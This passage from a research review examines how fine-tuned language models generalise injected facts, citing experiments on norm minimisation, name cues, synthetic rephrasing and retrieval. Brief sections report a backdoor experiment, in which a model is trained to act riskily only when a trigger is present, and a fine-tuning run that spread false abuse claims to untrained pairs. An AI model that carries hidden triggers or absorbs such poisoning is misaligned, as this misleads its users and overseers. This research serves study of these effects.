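and require a margin of at least 1 for every trained statement and every wrong answer. Long training then tends towards a matrix that meets this requirement with the smallest possible norm, a measure of the matrix's overall size. The two versions of the model minimise different norms:

- With one merged matrix, training minimises the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries.
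- With separate matrices, training favours a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. These numbers measure the strength of the independent patterns in the matrix.

The nuclear norm comes in because training keeps the two factors small, and the smallest total size of two factors that multiply to W is exactly the nuclear norm of W:

‖W‖* = minimum of ½(‖W_O‖² + ‖W_V‖²) over all pairs with W_O W_Vᵀ = W

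where the norms on the right are Frobenius norms.

A small example, which is not from Huang and colleagues' paper, shows the difference. Nell Brandt and Mara Venn both live in Tokyo, and the training text says that Nell's card is green. Suppose that training has set three entries to 1 and left the fourth, x, open:

| | Nell Brandt | Mara Venn |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 1 | 1 |
| green | 1 | x |

This matrix has two singular values. Their squares add up to 3 + x², and their product is |x − 1|. The nuclear norm is therefore √(3 + x² + 2|x − 1|), while the Frobenius norm is √(3 + x²).

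| x | Nuclear norm | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 2.06 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.50 | 2.29 |

Minimising the nuclear norm fills in the missing entry with x = 1, which makes the two women's columns identical. Minimising the Frobenius norm leaves the entry empty, at x = 0, because any other value would add to the sum of squares.

The experiment had four people without a stated implication for each person with one. Adding three more columns like Mara Venn's to match that ratio changes the nuclear norm to √(6 + 4x² + 4|x − 1|), which is smallest at x = 0.5, so the missing entries get half the value of the trained one.

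Huang and colleagues prove the general version. Let m_train be the number of people in each group whose implication the training text states, and m_test the number for whom it states only the fact. With separate matrices, the margin for an untrained implication is

margin ≥ min(√(m_train / m_test), 1)

A 20/80 split gives √(4/16) = 0.5. With the merged matrix, the margin between the right implication and any other is 0, so green and red tie.

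The bound depends on the ratio of the two groups, not their absolute size. Even one stated implication for every 99 people without one gives a margin of about 0.1. A small margin can still lead to a confident answer, because the weights keep growing as training continues and all the margins grow with them. When the trained answers reach a margin of 10, the untrained ones in a 20/80 split have a margin of at least 5, which makes the right implication about 148 times as probable as any single alternative.

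An experiment with the one-layer model agreed with the theory. It used 80 people in 20 groups of four, and the training data included the implication for only one person per group. Both versions fitted the training statements perfectly, but only the one with separate matrices got the withheld implications right. According to another theorem, if the merged version can also learn where to pay attention and starts from uniform weights, its loss on the withheld implications can never fall below ln 20, or about 3.0, the loss from guessing among the 20 implications.

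The researchers also plotted a solution with three groups to show what the separate matrices store. Each person is a vector in a plane, and the vectors for members of the same group point the same way. The vectors for the two relations are perpendicular to that plane and point in opposite directions. Adding one of them to a person's vector gives a vector close to the one for that group's fact, and adding the other gives a vector close to the one for its implication. A new person whose fact places them in the group gets the implication too.

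### From one layer to a real model

The proof has gaps even for the small model. With separate matrices, it shows that training approaches a point meeting the first-order conditions for a minimum. Huang and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that training reaches the minimum itself when there are more than two possible answers. The bound also assumes fixed attention and a technical condition on the solution. The one-layer experiment makes these gaps less worrying.

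A bigger problem is how much a one-layer model differs from a full language model. Feng and colleagues traced new facts in OLMo mainly to MLPs, which the small model doesn't have. The large models were also trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's updates and may not favour the same solutions as plain gradient descent.

The theorem also conflicts with evidence that order matters. Its smallest-norm solution depends only on which statements are in the training set, but in the dax experiment, the order of the sentences affected how well OLMo did on new names. Huang and colleagues put all the statements into every training step, so order could not affect their results. The two findings are compatible if ordinary fine-tuning stops long before it reaches the theorem's solution, but then the theorem seldom describes the models that developers train.

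The theory also doesn't distinguish true pairs from false ones. Its symbols have no meaning, so it gives the same margin to "speaks French" and "codes in Java". In the real models, the true pairs did better in every row of the table, and Huang and colleagues suggest this is because those pairs agree with what the models learned in pretraining.

That explanation weakens the case for a single mechanism. When Feng and colleagues taught OLMo only where people live, without stating anybody's language, it still ranked the right language first every time, using the extractive structures from pretraining. The low ranks for true pairs in Huang and colleagues' experiment may therefore depend little on the four stated examples per group, whereas those for arbitrary pairs could only have come from the examples. Repeating the experiment without any stated implications would test this. If the ranks stayed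 low for the true pairs but rose to about 2 for the arbitrary ones, the models would be using links from two different sources.

The same mechanism could still produce the last step in both cases. A name that the model associates with Paris may trigger whatever else the model has linked to Paris. The model learned the link to French in pretraining and the link to Java in fine-tuning.

### Links that exist before fine-tuning

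Links from pretraining can be false too. Peng, An and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, looked for them in Llama 3 models by comparing answers to related prompts, such as "X lives in the city of" and "X lives in the country of". They put 10,000 different words in place of X and recorded the model's logits, the raw scores it gives each possible next word before turning them into probabilities. They then used half the words to fit a linear map from one set of scores to the other:

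country scores = W · city scores + b

The map predicted the scores for the remaining words well (correlation 0.89). Each entry of this W shows how strongly a higher score for one city goes with a higher score for one country. For 42% of cities, the largest entry was for the correct country.

The map also roughly predicts what a training step does. When the model learns that somebody lives in Shanghai, the score of China tends to rise by about the amount that W gives. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama on facts of one kind and tested the related kind:

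| Taught, then tested | Correlation of scores | Right answers | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| City, then country | 0.89 | 53.7% | 0.8% |
| CEO, then company | 0.55 | 4.3% | 1.0% |
| X + 1, then X + 2 | 0.93 | 0.0% | 9.1% |

The sums have the highest correlation but the worst result. Their map mostly connects each number to itself, so a model that learns that X + 1 is 5 also answers that X + 2 is 5, and it consistently carries over the wrong answer in this way. Some cities produce the same kind of error. The map ties Indianapolis more closely to India than to the United States, and a model taught that someone lives in Indianapolis places them in India.

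No fine-tuning sentence mentioned Indianapolis and India together, so this is a different source of error from the one Huang and colleagues studied. Peng and colleagues blame the superficial similarity of the two words. How common a country's name is also matters. The map links Helsinki much more strongly to Finland than to Sweden, but the model answered "Sweden", which had a much higher probability to begin with.

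A developer could use such a map to look for likely errors before fine-tuning, but it would not include links that fine-tuning itself creates, such as the one between Paris and Java.

Peng and colleagues ran an experiment that is hard to reconcile with the idea that any regular pattern carries over. They kept Llama's vocabulary representations, the vectors that stand for each word at the model's input and output, and replaced everything in between with an averaging step and one small network. They trained the network on 1,024 pairs of statements, each pair about one person's city and country, then taught it new people's cities and tested it on their countries.

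| What the training pairs said | Right answers for new people |
|---|---|
| Shanghai is in China, Tokyo in Japan, Paris in France | 97.7% |
| Shanghai is in Japan, Tokyo in France, Paris in China | 22.7% |
| The true pairs, with every name cut to its first letter | 36.7% |

The switched pairs are as regular as the true ones, and the network trained on them for as long, so the first two scores should be close if only co-occurrence mattered. Peng and colleagues conclude that successful transfer depends heavily on what pretraining stored in the word vectors.

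The disagreement with Huang and colleagues comes partly from scoring, since a model can rank an answer high among ten candidates without ever giving it first. Their results also show the same trend, since all five models did worse with wrong languages than with true ones. Together, the two experiments suggest that co-occurrence can link any two attributes, but that the link forms much more easily when it agrees with pretraining.

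### Clues in a name

Raul and Mara Venn each have at least one stated fact, but a learned pattern can also reach wholly unseen entities if their names contain cues the model can use. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* with 20,000 invented people modelled on the bioS biographies. They tied each surname to particular attributes. A person had the attribute tied to their surname with probability ρ, and otherwise received one drawn uniformly from all possible values.

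The researchers trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch on half the people, and also continued pretraining an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model. As ρ rose, the models increasingly gave people they hadn't been trained on the attributes associated with their surnames, with high confidence.

As with the Orchard and Capital companies, going by the name is the best available strategy if the same procedure generates the strangers. With k possible values, it gives the right answer with probability

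ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

For ρ = 0.9 and 200 birth cities, that is just over 90%.

Wang, Dong and colleagues also prove, for a simplified type of learner, that any version which generalises well must rely on such correlations. A version that memorises each example separately avoids these errors but learns almost nothing that applies to new cases. This is a serious obstacle to removing false transfer while keeping the rest. When a surname is the only evidence about a person, the same rule produces both right and wrong answers.

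### A single added vector

Some transfer seems to need no links between people's attributes. *Out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses "out-of-context reasoning" more broadly than Huang and colleagues do, for any conclusion that requires real reasoning not shown in the prompt. For example, a model might train on the distances between "City 12345" and various other places, and then be able to identify City 12345 as Tokyo, even though the training text never says that the two names refer to the same place.

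Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found a surprisingly simple cause for some of these results. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on four tasks:

- In the locations task, the model learned distances and directions from a city with a code name, and had to identify the city.
- In the functions task, it learned the outputs of a function with a random name, such as 3x + 2, and had to describe the function.
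- In the risk task, it learned to make consistently risky or consistently safe choices, and had to say which kind it preferred.
- In the backdoor task, it learned to choose riskily only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and had to report that it had such a trigger.

One experiment put a LoRA adapter on a single layer and recorded what the adapter added to the model's internal state on 20 tokens of a training prompt and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. For most of the tasks, nearly all of these additions lay along one line, meaning the adapter added almost the same vector whatever the text was about.

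The researchers then replaced the adapter with a single trained vector, added to the model's internal state. The vector did at least as well as the adapter on every task except the backdoor one. They hypothesize that the original model already represents concepts such as risk or Tokyo and uses them in many kinds of answer. Fine-tuning would then only have to push the model's internal state towards the right concept to change all those answers together.

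A vector added to every prompt can't explain the results of Huang and colleagues, because it would push the model towards the same answer for everyone, and each of their five groups needed a different answer. But for locations and functions, Wang, Engels and colleagues added the vector only at the code name. A separate vector for each name could work for Raul too, by making later layers process his name like that of someone in Paris. This would resemble what Nief and colleagues call enrichment, and the model would still need a link from Paris to Java to answer "Java".

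The evidence for this account is also uneven. Adapters on all the layers, the more usual arrangement, hardly learned to identify the hidden cities and functions, so the explanation applies mainly to single-layer adapters. Neither method taught the model to report its backdoor, which leaves open whether a vector could account for harder cases. The trained vectors didn't resemble the difference between the model's representations of the real name and the code name, which was the obvious candidate. Runs with different random seeds also produced quite different vectors for the same function.

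### When words appear together

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) concluded in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* that learning co-occurrence keeps new facts from being useful. This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, but Zhang, Li and Wu use "co-occurrence" more narrowly, to mean that the words themselves appear together in a passage.

Researchers invented 20 countries, gave each a capital, and made each capital famous for an animal. For instance, Andoria's capital is Copperton, and Copperton is famous for its lion. After fine-tuning on plain statements of these facts in ten wordings, Llama 3 8B answered every direct question correctly. But it correctly answered only 39% of questions that needed two facts, such as which animal Andoria's capital is famous for.

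They also compared the probability of the right word after an ordinary statement and after its negation. A model that had learned the fact should give "Copperton" a high probability after "The capital city of Andoria is" and a much lower one after "The capital city of Andoria is not". The two probabilities were about equal. The model had learned to associate these words, and the "not" had little effect.

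Other training passages expressed the facts indirectly. A passage might give each of several cities a colour and add that Andoria's capital is the green one. Copperton then appeared with Andoria no more often than the other cities did. After training on these passages, the same model answered 93% of the two-fact questions.

The two results are compatible because Huang and colleagues tested whether a pattern shared by several people extends to another person, while Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model can reason with a single fact. A model could well extend "codes in Java" to everyone in Paris and still mishandle a sentence about who does not live there. Extending an attribute to new people is therefore weak evidence that a model understands the facts it uses.

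Evans cites experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues in which models were more likely to absorb claims from reliable sources than from unreliable ones. This could help keep out false statements, but it offers little protection against accidental patterns. If a reliable source correctly reports that Alice lives in Paris and codes in Java, a model may still learn the false rule that Parisians code in Java. No sentence states that rule, so the model can't discount it based on its source.

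## Does more varied training text make injected facts usable?

New facts may stay isolated because fine-tuning teaches them poorly, or because the training text was too thin. Pretraining text describes Tokyo in many different ways, but an invented person may appear in only one short biography. If fine-tuning is the cause, a model should be able to use facts it learns in pretraining, even from thin text. If thin text is the cause, facts learned from it in pretraining should also stay isolated, and more varied text should make fine-tuned facts usable.

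### One biography or five

In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li used their extraction test on the bioS biographies to measure the effect of pretraining on text with little variety. They trained a small model from scratch on everyone's biography, then on six questions about each person in half the group. They then tested it on the same questions about the other half.

| Text about each person | Accuracy on the other half |
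|---|---|
| One biography, sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One biography, sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five different orders | about 70% |
| Five rewordings, all in the standard order | about 41% |
| Five rewordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

The model trained on one biography per person had memorised the text almost perfectly. Given the start of a biography, it predicted the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy. It could also learn the answers for the first half of the people, but this didn't help it with the second half. Its 9.7% accuracy there came largely from birth dates, which it got right 33% of the time. A model five times larger that saw each biography 1,350 times did no better.

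To find out what the extra biographies changed, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the trained models and fitted a nearly linear classifier to their internal states just before each of the six facts in a biography. With one biography per person, the classifier could identify a person's employer less than 3% of the time before the earlier facts, but over 99% of the time just before the employer's name. In Anya Forger's case, the model had apparently learned to predict "Meta Platforms" from all the preceding text, including her birth date, city, university and major, whereas a question about her employer provides only her name.

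The model can take this shortcut and still reach a low training loss. With 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 cities, the first two facts identify almost everyone, so the model can predict the employer almost perfectly without linking it to the name. In the standard order, only the birth date comes straight after the name, which explains why the model did best on that attribute.

Shuffling and rewording remove the shortcut, because the facts before the employer differ from one biography to the next and only the name stays the same. In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies, the linear classifier could read all six facts with nearly 100% accuracy from the first point onwards. The classifier's accuracy at reading a fact from the name alone closely tracked the models' accuracy on questions about that fact.

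### Practice that helps with other people's facts

Facts can also be made usable without rewording them. In *mixed training*, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model from the start on everyone's biographies together with questions about half the people. Accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6%, even with one biography per person. Questions made up about 80% of the training entries. The model first memorised answers from the questions, then connected them to the biographies of the same people, and then began to answer questions about everyone else. The researchers compare this to studying past exam papers to pass a test.

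Another experiment added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, to a "minority" group with one biography each. Fine-tuning used questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on questions about the minority group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them hadn't changed. General text from Wikipedia and books didn't have this effect, so the extra text apparently has to resemble the text the model needs to learn from.

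The model learned a way of storing facts that carried over between entities, but it still had to be trained on each minority person's biography before it could give their birthplace.

These results show that facts learned in pretraining can also end up isolated when the training text varies too little. They don't show that varied text solves the problem in fine-tuning, since the models learned all the biographies in pretraining. Allen-Zhu and Li advise rewriting important texts before pretraining, because it is often too late to fix the problem during fine-tuning.

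Many researchers now vary their training data from the start. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) cites the finding that five versions can be enough, but describes generating 200 to 300 short texts about each invented entity in each language.

### Facts learned by rote

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, found that a model can extract facts even from extremely repetitive text. They had GPT-4 invent 100 facts for each of five relations, such as a person's mother or a book's author. In the first phase, a model with ordinary pretraining saw each fact 20 times in exactly the same form. For example, one line was the name Gene Finley, a meaningless symbol and the name Cody Ross, with nothing in the text to indicate that the symbol stood for "mother".

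In the second phase, the model trained for one pass on ordinary questions about 50 of the 100 facts in each relation, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" All 50 questions had the same wording. The researchers then tested the model with ten other wordings. Qwen2.5-1.5B's average accuracy rose from 36% after the first phase to 76% after the second. All eight models they tried, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, improved substantially.

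Once the model had memorised the facts thoroughly, it needed very little practice answering questions. After memorising 100 book authors, it trained on one question about one book for eight passes. It then correctly answered every question in that wording and 76% of questions in other wordings. More repetition in the first phase also helped. After six passes in that phase, the model could already recall every author from the symbol, and training on 50 questions brought it to 89% on new wordings. With ten first-phase passes, it reached 98%.

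The scoring was generous, since an answer counted as right if the correct name appeared anywhere in the first 50 tokens. A stricter measure, the probability of the exact answer on new wordings, rose from about 0 to only 0.17. Even so, the second phase clearly made available many facts that its questions had not covered.

The two experiments differ in what came between the name and the value, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the bioS result. In the rote-learning experiment, only the symbol came between them, so the model couldn't use other facts as a shortcut to the value. Ordinary pretraining had also taught the model to answer questions about mothers and authors. Together, the experiments suggest that the model has to link a fact to the entity's name to use it, and that varied text is one of several ways to create that link.

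Facts learned by rote remained hard to use for anything beyond extraction. After Wu, Das and colleagues trained the model on reversed questions about some mothers, it correctly answered 26% of reversed questions about the others. On questions that combined two facts, accuracy was 14% after a first phase of 0, 5, 10 or 15 passes, and 36% after 20. That single jump needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. With both facts in the prompt, the model scored 95%.

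The second phase can also attach a false meaning to a fact. After the model had memorised 100 mother-child pairs, the researchers fine-tuned it on statements that 50 of the mothers abused their children. The model extended the claim to the other 50 pairs, while still answering ordinary questions about them correctly.

### How many questions fine-tuning needs

In both experiments, practice questions about some facts made other facts extractable. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, work out how many questions this takes in a simplified model with one attention layer and one MLP. Each pretraining sentence contains filler, a person, one of R possible wordings of the relation (such as "was born in" or "hails from") and an answer. Each well-known fact appears in K of these wordings, chosen at random, and each rare fact appears in one.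 Fine-tuning then uses n questions about well-known facts, all in the same format.

In this model, pretraining ties each answer partly to the person and partly to the wording. A question leaves out the wording, so fine-tuning has to connect the question format to the wordings in which the model learned its facts. Each practice question connects the format to about K of them. Once the questions have covered all the wordings, the format works for people whom fine-tuning never mentioned. Fine-tuning therefore has to cover the wordings, which Xu and Chen call relation templates, but it doesn't have to revisit every fact. With enough questions, they prove that

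error on the other facts ≤ R · exp(−nK² / 2R²)

Suppose there are 50 wordings and 2,000 practice questions. If each fact appears in five wordings, the error is at most 0.2%. If each appears in only one, the formula gives a bound above 1, which doesn't limit the error. Under the same theorem, when nK/R falls below a certain constant, the error can stay above a fixed level however long fine-tuning lasts, so the facts are stored but the model can't give them as answers. Low-rank fine-tuning needs more questions, in proportion to R² instead of R.

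This helps explain why rote learning worked. The meaningless symbol was the only wording for each relation, so one practice question could cover it.

The formula predicts the bioS results poorly. Allen-Zhu and Li used about 50 wordings per attribute and practice questions about 50,000 people. With one biography per person, the formula again predicts an error of at most 0.2%, but the real error was about 90%. The bioS models had stored the facts badly because they learned to predict one fact from another in the same biography, such as someone's employer from their birth date. This can't happen in the theory, where each sentence contains only one fact, and the theorem only covers making well-stored facts accessible.

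Xu and Chen's own experiments follow the predicted trends. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on films and their directors. The model correctly answered more questions about other films when fine-tuning covered more films and when pretraining used more wordings. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B on the capitals of places with popular Wikipedia pages gave 26% accuracy on other places, compared with 21% after fine-tuning on places with obscure pages. The Llama result is weaker evidence because popular and obscure places differ in more than the number of wordings.

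### Turning a few documents into many

When a text exists in only one version, such as a company manual, another language model can rewrite it many times before training. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, using 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. Training Llama 3 8B on the originals made it slightly worse at answering questions about them. Training on rephrased versions improved its answers, but each additional batch helped less.

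A method called EntiGraph worked better. It prompts a model to list the people, places and concepts in a document, then to write about how particular pairs and triples of them are related. GPT-4 wrote 455 million tokens this way, 350 times the length of the original documents. Training on this text raised Llama's accuracy on four-option questions from 39.5% to 56.2%, without the documents in the prompt. Llama without this training scored 60.4% with retrieval, so the gain from EntiGraph was about 80% as large as the gain from retrieval.

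The new text contains no information that wasn't in the documents. To explain why it helps, Yang and colleagues represent what the model knows as a matrix M, with a row and a column for each entity. M(x, y) is 1 if the model knows how x is related to y, and 0 otherwise. Training on the documents sets an entry to 1 only if a document states that relation. EntiGraph then repeats two steps:

1. Pick two entities, x and y, at random.
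2. Look for a chain of stated relations that leads from x to y. If there is one, write a passage about it, which sets M(x, y) to 1, along with the entries that link x to everything on the way.

For example, one document might state that John Doe runs the Heron Bookshop, and another that the shop sells only atlases. The entry for John Doe and atlases starts at 0. When EntiGraph picks this pair, it connects them through the shop and writes a passage stating that he sells atlases. The documents never mention Lena Ostrow, so no chain leads to her, and every entry in her row stays at 0 however much text EntiGraph writes.

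The share of pairs that can ever be filled in therefore depends on the source text. If each entity has λ stated relations on average, placed at random among a very large number of entities, the final share is

(1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = exp(λ(ρ − 1))

This gives about 63% for two relations per entity and 88% for three. Accuracy should rise quickly toward these values at first, then more slowly as the easily found pairs run out. A curve of this form fitted Llama's results closely.

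The explanation assumes that training is pure memorisation, so the model learns each relation the text states and infers nothing further. GPT-4 inferred the further relations with the document in its prompt, and Llama memorised them. EntiGraph's success is therefore compatible with the view that fine-tuned facts stay isolated. The success of Lampinen and colleagues' augmented training data was also compatible with that view.

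### Rewording is not enough

The model probably knew something about these articles already, since it scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. In *Knowledge-Instruct*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2025) used entities that were certainly new. They made up names and short descriptions for 23 companies and had GPT-4o write an overview, a product catalogue and a quarterly report for each. They then taught the material to Llama 3.1 8B in different forms and asked it 690 open-ended questions.

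| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| The original documents | 4.2% |
| Each document rephrased 100 times | 17.7% |
| EntiGraph passages | 53.5% |
| Each fact separately, in several paraphrases | 81.8% |

After training on a hundred rephrasings, the model still could not answer most questions. The most successful method, Knowledge-Instruct, first extracts every fact from a document, checking several times for any it has missed. It then ensures each fact names its entity, paraphrases the fact, and turns it into the answer to a request such as "Tell me a fact about [company]." A rephrased report may name the company once and then list ten figures, which encourages the same shortcut that Allen-Zhu and Li found. In their experiments, repeating a person's full name in every sentence also made facts easier to extract.

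Part of Knowledge-Instruct's lead may come from the format of its training data. Llama was already a chat model, and Knowledge-Instruct's requests kept to the chat format. The other methods disrupted the model's chat ability and needed another round of chat training to restore it.

Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *KItCAT*, show that variety helps even when it is meaningless. During training, their method replaces random input tokens with other tokens or a blank marker, but the model still has to predict the original next token. The replacements change on every pass. On the same kind of invented company documents, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 14% to about 27%, roughly matching ten rephrasings per document with 15% of the computation. Combining replacements with rephrasings worked best. Because random replacements add no information about a company, they can only help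 by stopping the model from relying on an exact sequence of words, and some of the benefit of rephrasings probably comes from this too.

### Catching up with retrieval

By 2026, small models trained on varied text had matched retrieval on some tests. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) asked a model to propose ways to study each document, such as making a timeline or linking a fact to something familiar, and then to carry them out. They compared this with simpler methods on obscure questions about Wikipedia articles, using about 4 billion words of generated text for each. Llama 3.1 8B answered 16% of the questions correctly after repeated training on the articles themselves, 26% with paraphrases, 48% with generated questions and answers, and 66% with Active Reading.

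*SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same seven prompts to generate training text from every document. They ask for key concepts, a mind map, implications, difficult questions and answers, a case study, a discussion between two readers and a teacher's explanation. The researchers also tested variety separately from quantity by comparing each prompt alone with all seven together, using 22 million tokens of generated text in each case. Training on text from a single prompt gave 79% to 86% accuracy on questions about Wikipedia passages, and training on text from all seven gave 88%.

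SEAL trains the text generator by rewarding it when the model trained on its text answers well. SEAL performed best when there was little text, but its output became repetitive. At 120 million tokens it reached 74%, compared with 87% for plain rephrasing.

Each row below compares a trained model answering from memory with the untrained model given the documents. The rows use different models and questions, so they aren't comparable with each other.

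| Method and material | Untrained | Trained | Untrained, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntiGraph, articles and books | 39.5% | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| Active Reading, Wikipedia | 7.4% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Active Reading, company filings | 6.0% | 26.8% | 44.4% |
| SPA, Wikipedia passages | 31.3% | 91.3% | 91.4% |

The company filings required more reasoning, and the model did much better on them when given the documents. On Wikipedia, the trained model matched a weak baseline, because the 8-billion-parameter model without the added training isn't very good at using documents. A 70-billion-parameter Llama given the same articles scored 91%. The Wikipedia material also wasn't wholly new to the model. Lin and colleagues chose it partly because every major model has been trained on it several times.

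In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested EntiGraph, Active Reading, rephrasing and generated questions on the articles and books that Yang and colleagues had used. With each method, accuracy levelled off below that of retrieval. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on equal amounts of generated questions and Active Reading documents. Accuracy kept rising up to 700 million tokens and reached 67.0%, less than two percentage points above retrieval. Generating documents to help with a particular question widened the lead slightly.

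Han and colleagues tested what the questions contributed by replacing them with questions about unrelated medical records. The model still learned the articles and books more efficiently than from documents alone, so the practice questions taught it something general about answering from memory, much as questions about celebrities helped with other people in bioS. Questions about the articles and books themselves worked even better, because they also taught facts from those texts.

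These methods need a great deal of text. To match retrieval, a 14-billion-parameter model would need about 100 times as much generated text as the original documents contained, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model about 800 times. Adding more documents can also make a model less accurate on earlier ones. When Lin and colleagues expanded their set of articles 16-fold, accuracy on the original questions dropped substantially. They restored it by raising the learning rate and mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text, which made the process more like pretraining than fine-tuning.

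### The kind of fact and the training task

More varied training text is usually also longer and in a different format, and it often contains different facts. Zhao and colleagues tried to separate these factors by fine-tuning nearly 700 Gemini models. They took real people, animals and companies from Wikipedia and gave each one a fictional counterpart. For example, they matched a real comb jelly from the Red Sea with an invented one from Aldabra Atoll. Each fact had about 10,000 characters of training text, whatever the format. They kept only test questions that the original model answered correctly in all five attempts when its prompt contained the information.

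Once Zhao and colleagues had controlled for the other factors, it made little difference whether an entity was real or fictional. This fits Nief and colleagues' finding that models store facts about real and invented actors in similar ways. Three other factors did matter:

- **Format.** The advantage of question-answer pairs over encyclopedia-style articles held even for filling in blanks in such articles.
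- **Kind of fact.** Numbers were harder to learn than categories. The models usually got the order of magnitude right but not the number itself, for example giving 912 donors instead of 578.
- **Quantity.** Accuracy fell steadily as the number of facts grew from 20 to 4,000, although the amount of text per fact stayed the same.

The models remained poor at using the facts in multi-step reasoning, even after training on similar reasoning problems. They had 10,000 characters of training text per fact, so a shortage of text is unlikely to be the cause.

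The training task also affects how much a model retains. In *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025) turned 126 facts about events of 2024 into four kinds of exercise and fine-tuned several models on each kind. On reworded questions about the facts, average accuracy was 48% after training on questions and answers, 32% after filling in blanks, 20% after converting sentences into a structured data format and 17% after translating them from French into English. Most models scored 5% to 10% before training.

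Jan and colleagues attribute the gap to how deeply each task makes the model process the content. A simpler explanation is that the tasks differ in whether the prompt contains the fact. In the translation exercise, the French sentence in the prompt contains it, so the model can lower its loss by translating well without storing anything. The conversion exercise has the same weakness. A question or fill-in-the-blank exercise leaves out the key information, so the model has to supply it from its weights.

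Even the models trained on questions and answers had trouble applying the facts. Five models scored between 21% and 30% on broader questions that people wrote to test understanding.

### What variety has not shown

A lack of variety in training text explains much of the failure to extract facts. It can cause that failure in pretraining, and more varied text largely fixes it in fine-tuning, including for companies that were new to the model. But it doesn't explain every failure to use new facts. Berglund and colleagues used 30 paraphrases per fact, and their models still couldn't recall the facts in the reverse direction. Balesni and colleagues also used 30, and their models couldn't combine two new facts without writing out the intermediate step.

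A possible exception comes from Tang and colleagues, who tested SPA on questions that require combining information from several news articles. Llama 3 8B improved from 73% to 88%, although SPA rewrites existing text and has no step for connecting articles. The gain is hard to interpret. Varied text may have made the facts easier to combine, but the model scored 73% before it had studied the articles, so it must have been getting many answers from general knowledge or guesswork.

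None of these experiments shows that varied text helps with entities it doesn't cover. The model had read the biographies of the "unseen" people in bioS, who were missing only from the practice questions. Likewise, the model in Xu and Chen's theorem had already seen the facts left out of fine-tuning, and the document methods were tested on documents the model had studied. A skill at storing or retrieving facts did carry over from celebrities to other people, and from medical records to books, but no model worked out an attribute that the text had left out.

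An experiment with the coloured cards could settle both questions. Every fact would appear 50 times in the fine-tuning text, in one wording for the first group of models, five for the second and 50 for the third, so that only the variety differed. The experimenter would delete any generated sentence that stated a tested conclusion, and compare models that recalled the facts equally well. A parallel set of models would be trained on the same text during pretraining. If a lack of varied wording causes isolation, the models trained on 50 wordings should be better at chaining two new facts, whether they learned them in pretraining or fine-tuning. If fine-tuning is the cause, only the models that learned the facts in pretraining should improve.

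The same models would then answer questions about people whose cards the text never mentions. Mara Venn's city is in the fine-tuning text and Emperor Naruhito's is in the pretraining text, so more accurate answers about their cards would show that variety helps models apply the link between city and colour to new people. Questions about Lena Ostrow and about a second, randomly assigned attribute would serve as controls, and accuracy on them should stay at chance. If the models trained on 50 wordings still became more confident in their answers to the control questions, variety would be strengthening false patterns along with true ones.

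## What predicts the right answer for an entity left out of training?

Models sometimes answer correctly about an entity that the training text left out. Researchers have linked this to clues in the entity's name, to partial knowledge the model had before fine-tuning, and to how clearly the model's internal representation of the entity shows the relevant category. These explanations predict success for different entities.

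### Guessing from a company's name

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, trained models on a table of 10 million real Chinese companies. The table has 22 fields, including each company's founding date, legal representative, longitude and registered capital (the sum its owners commit when they register it). The models had 20 million to 500 million parameters, and most started from random weights. They were trained to produce the value of a field given the company's name and the field. The researchers then tested them on companies left out of training. Models with no pretraining had never seen these companies, so the name was their only evidence about each one.

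For most fields, a model with 44 million parameters got some of these companies exactly right. Individual answers show how it did so:

| Company left out of training | Field | Model's answer | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhangjiajie Jiahao Construction Engineering | longitude | 110.4939900034971 | 110.4939900034971 |
| Zhangjiajie Changtu Construction | longitude | 110.4939900034971 | 110.490945197 |
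| Zhangjiajie Yiming Life Supermarket | longitude | 110.4939900034971 | 110.48127269239656 |
| Yongzhou City Handsome Sister Fruit Shop | capital | ¥10,000 | ¥10,000 |
| Yueyang City Chenghong Fruit Shop | capital | ¥10,000 | ¥100,000 |
| Xiangtan Urban Development Investment and Management Group | capital | ¥100 million | ¥1 billion |

The training data included the longitude of an agricultural company in the city of Zhangjiajie. The model gave that same longitude for all three omitted companies with Zhangjiajie in their names. It was exactly right for one, probably because the database places several companies at one default point in the city. The other two answers were only about 300 metres and 1.2 kilometres out, but exact match counts them as failures. The model guessed registered capital in a similar way. A fruit shop in the training data had ¥10,000, so the model gave other fruit shops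 the same amount, and it gave investment companies far more.

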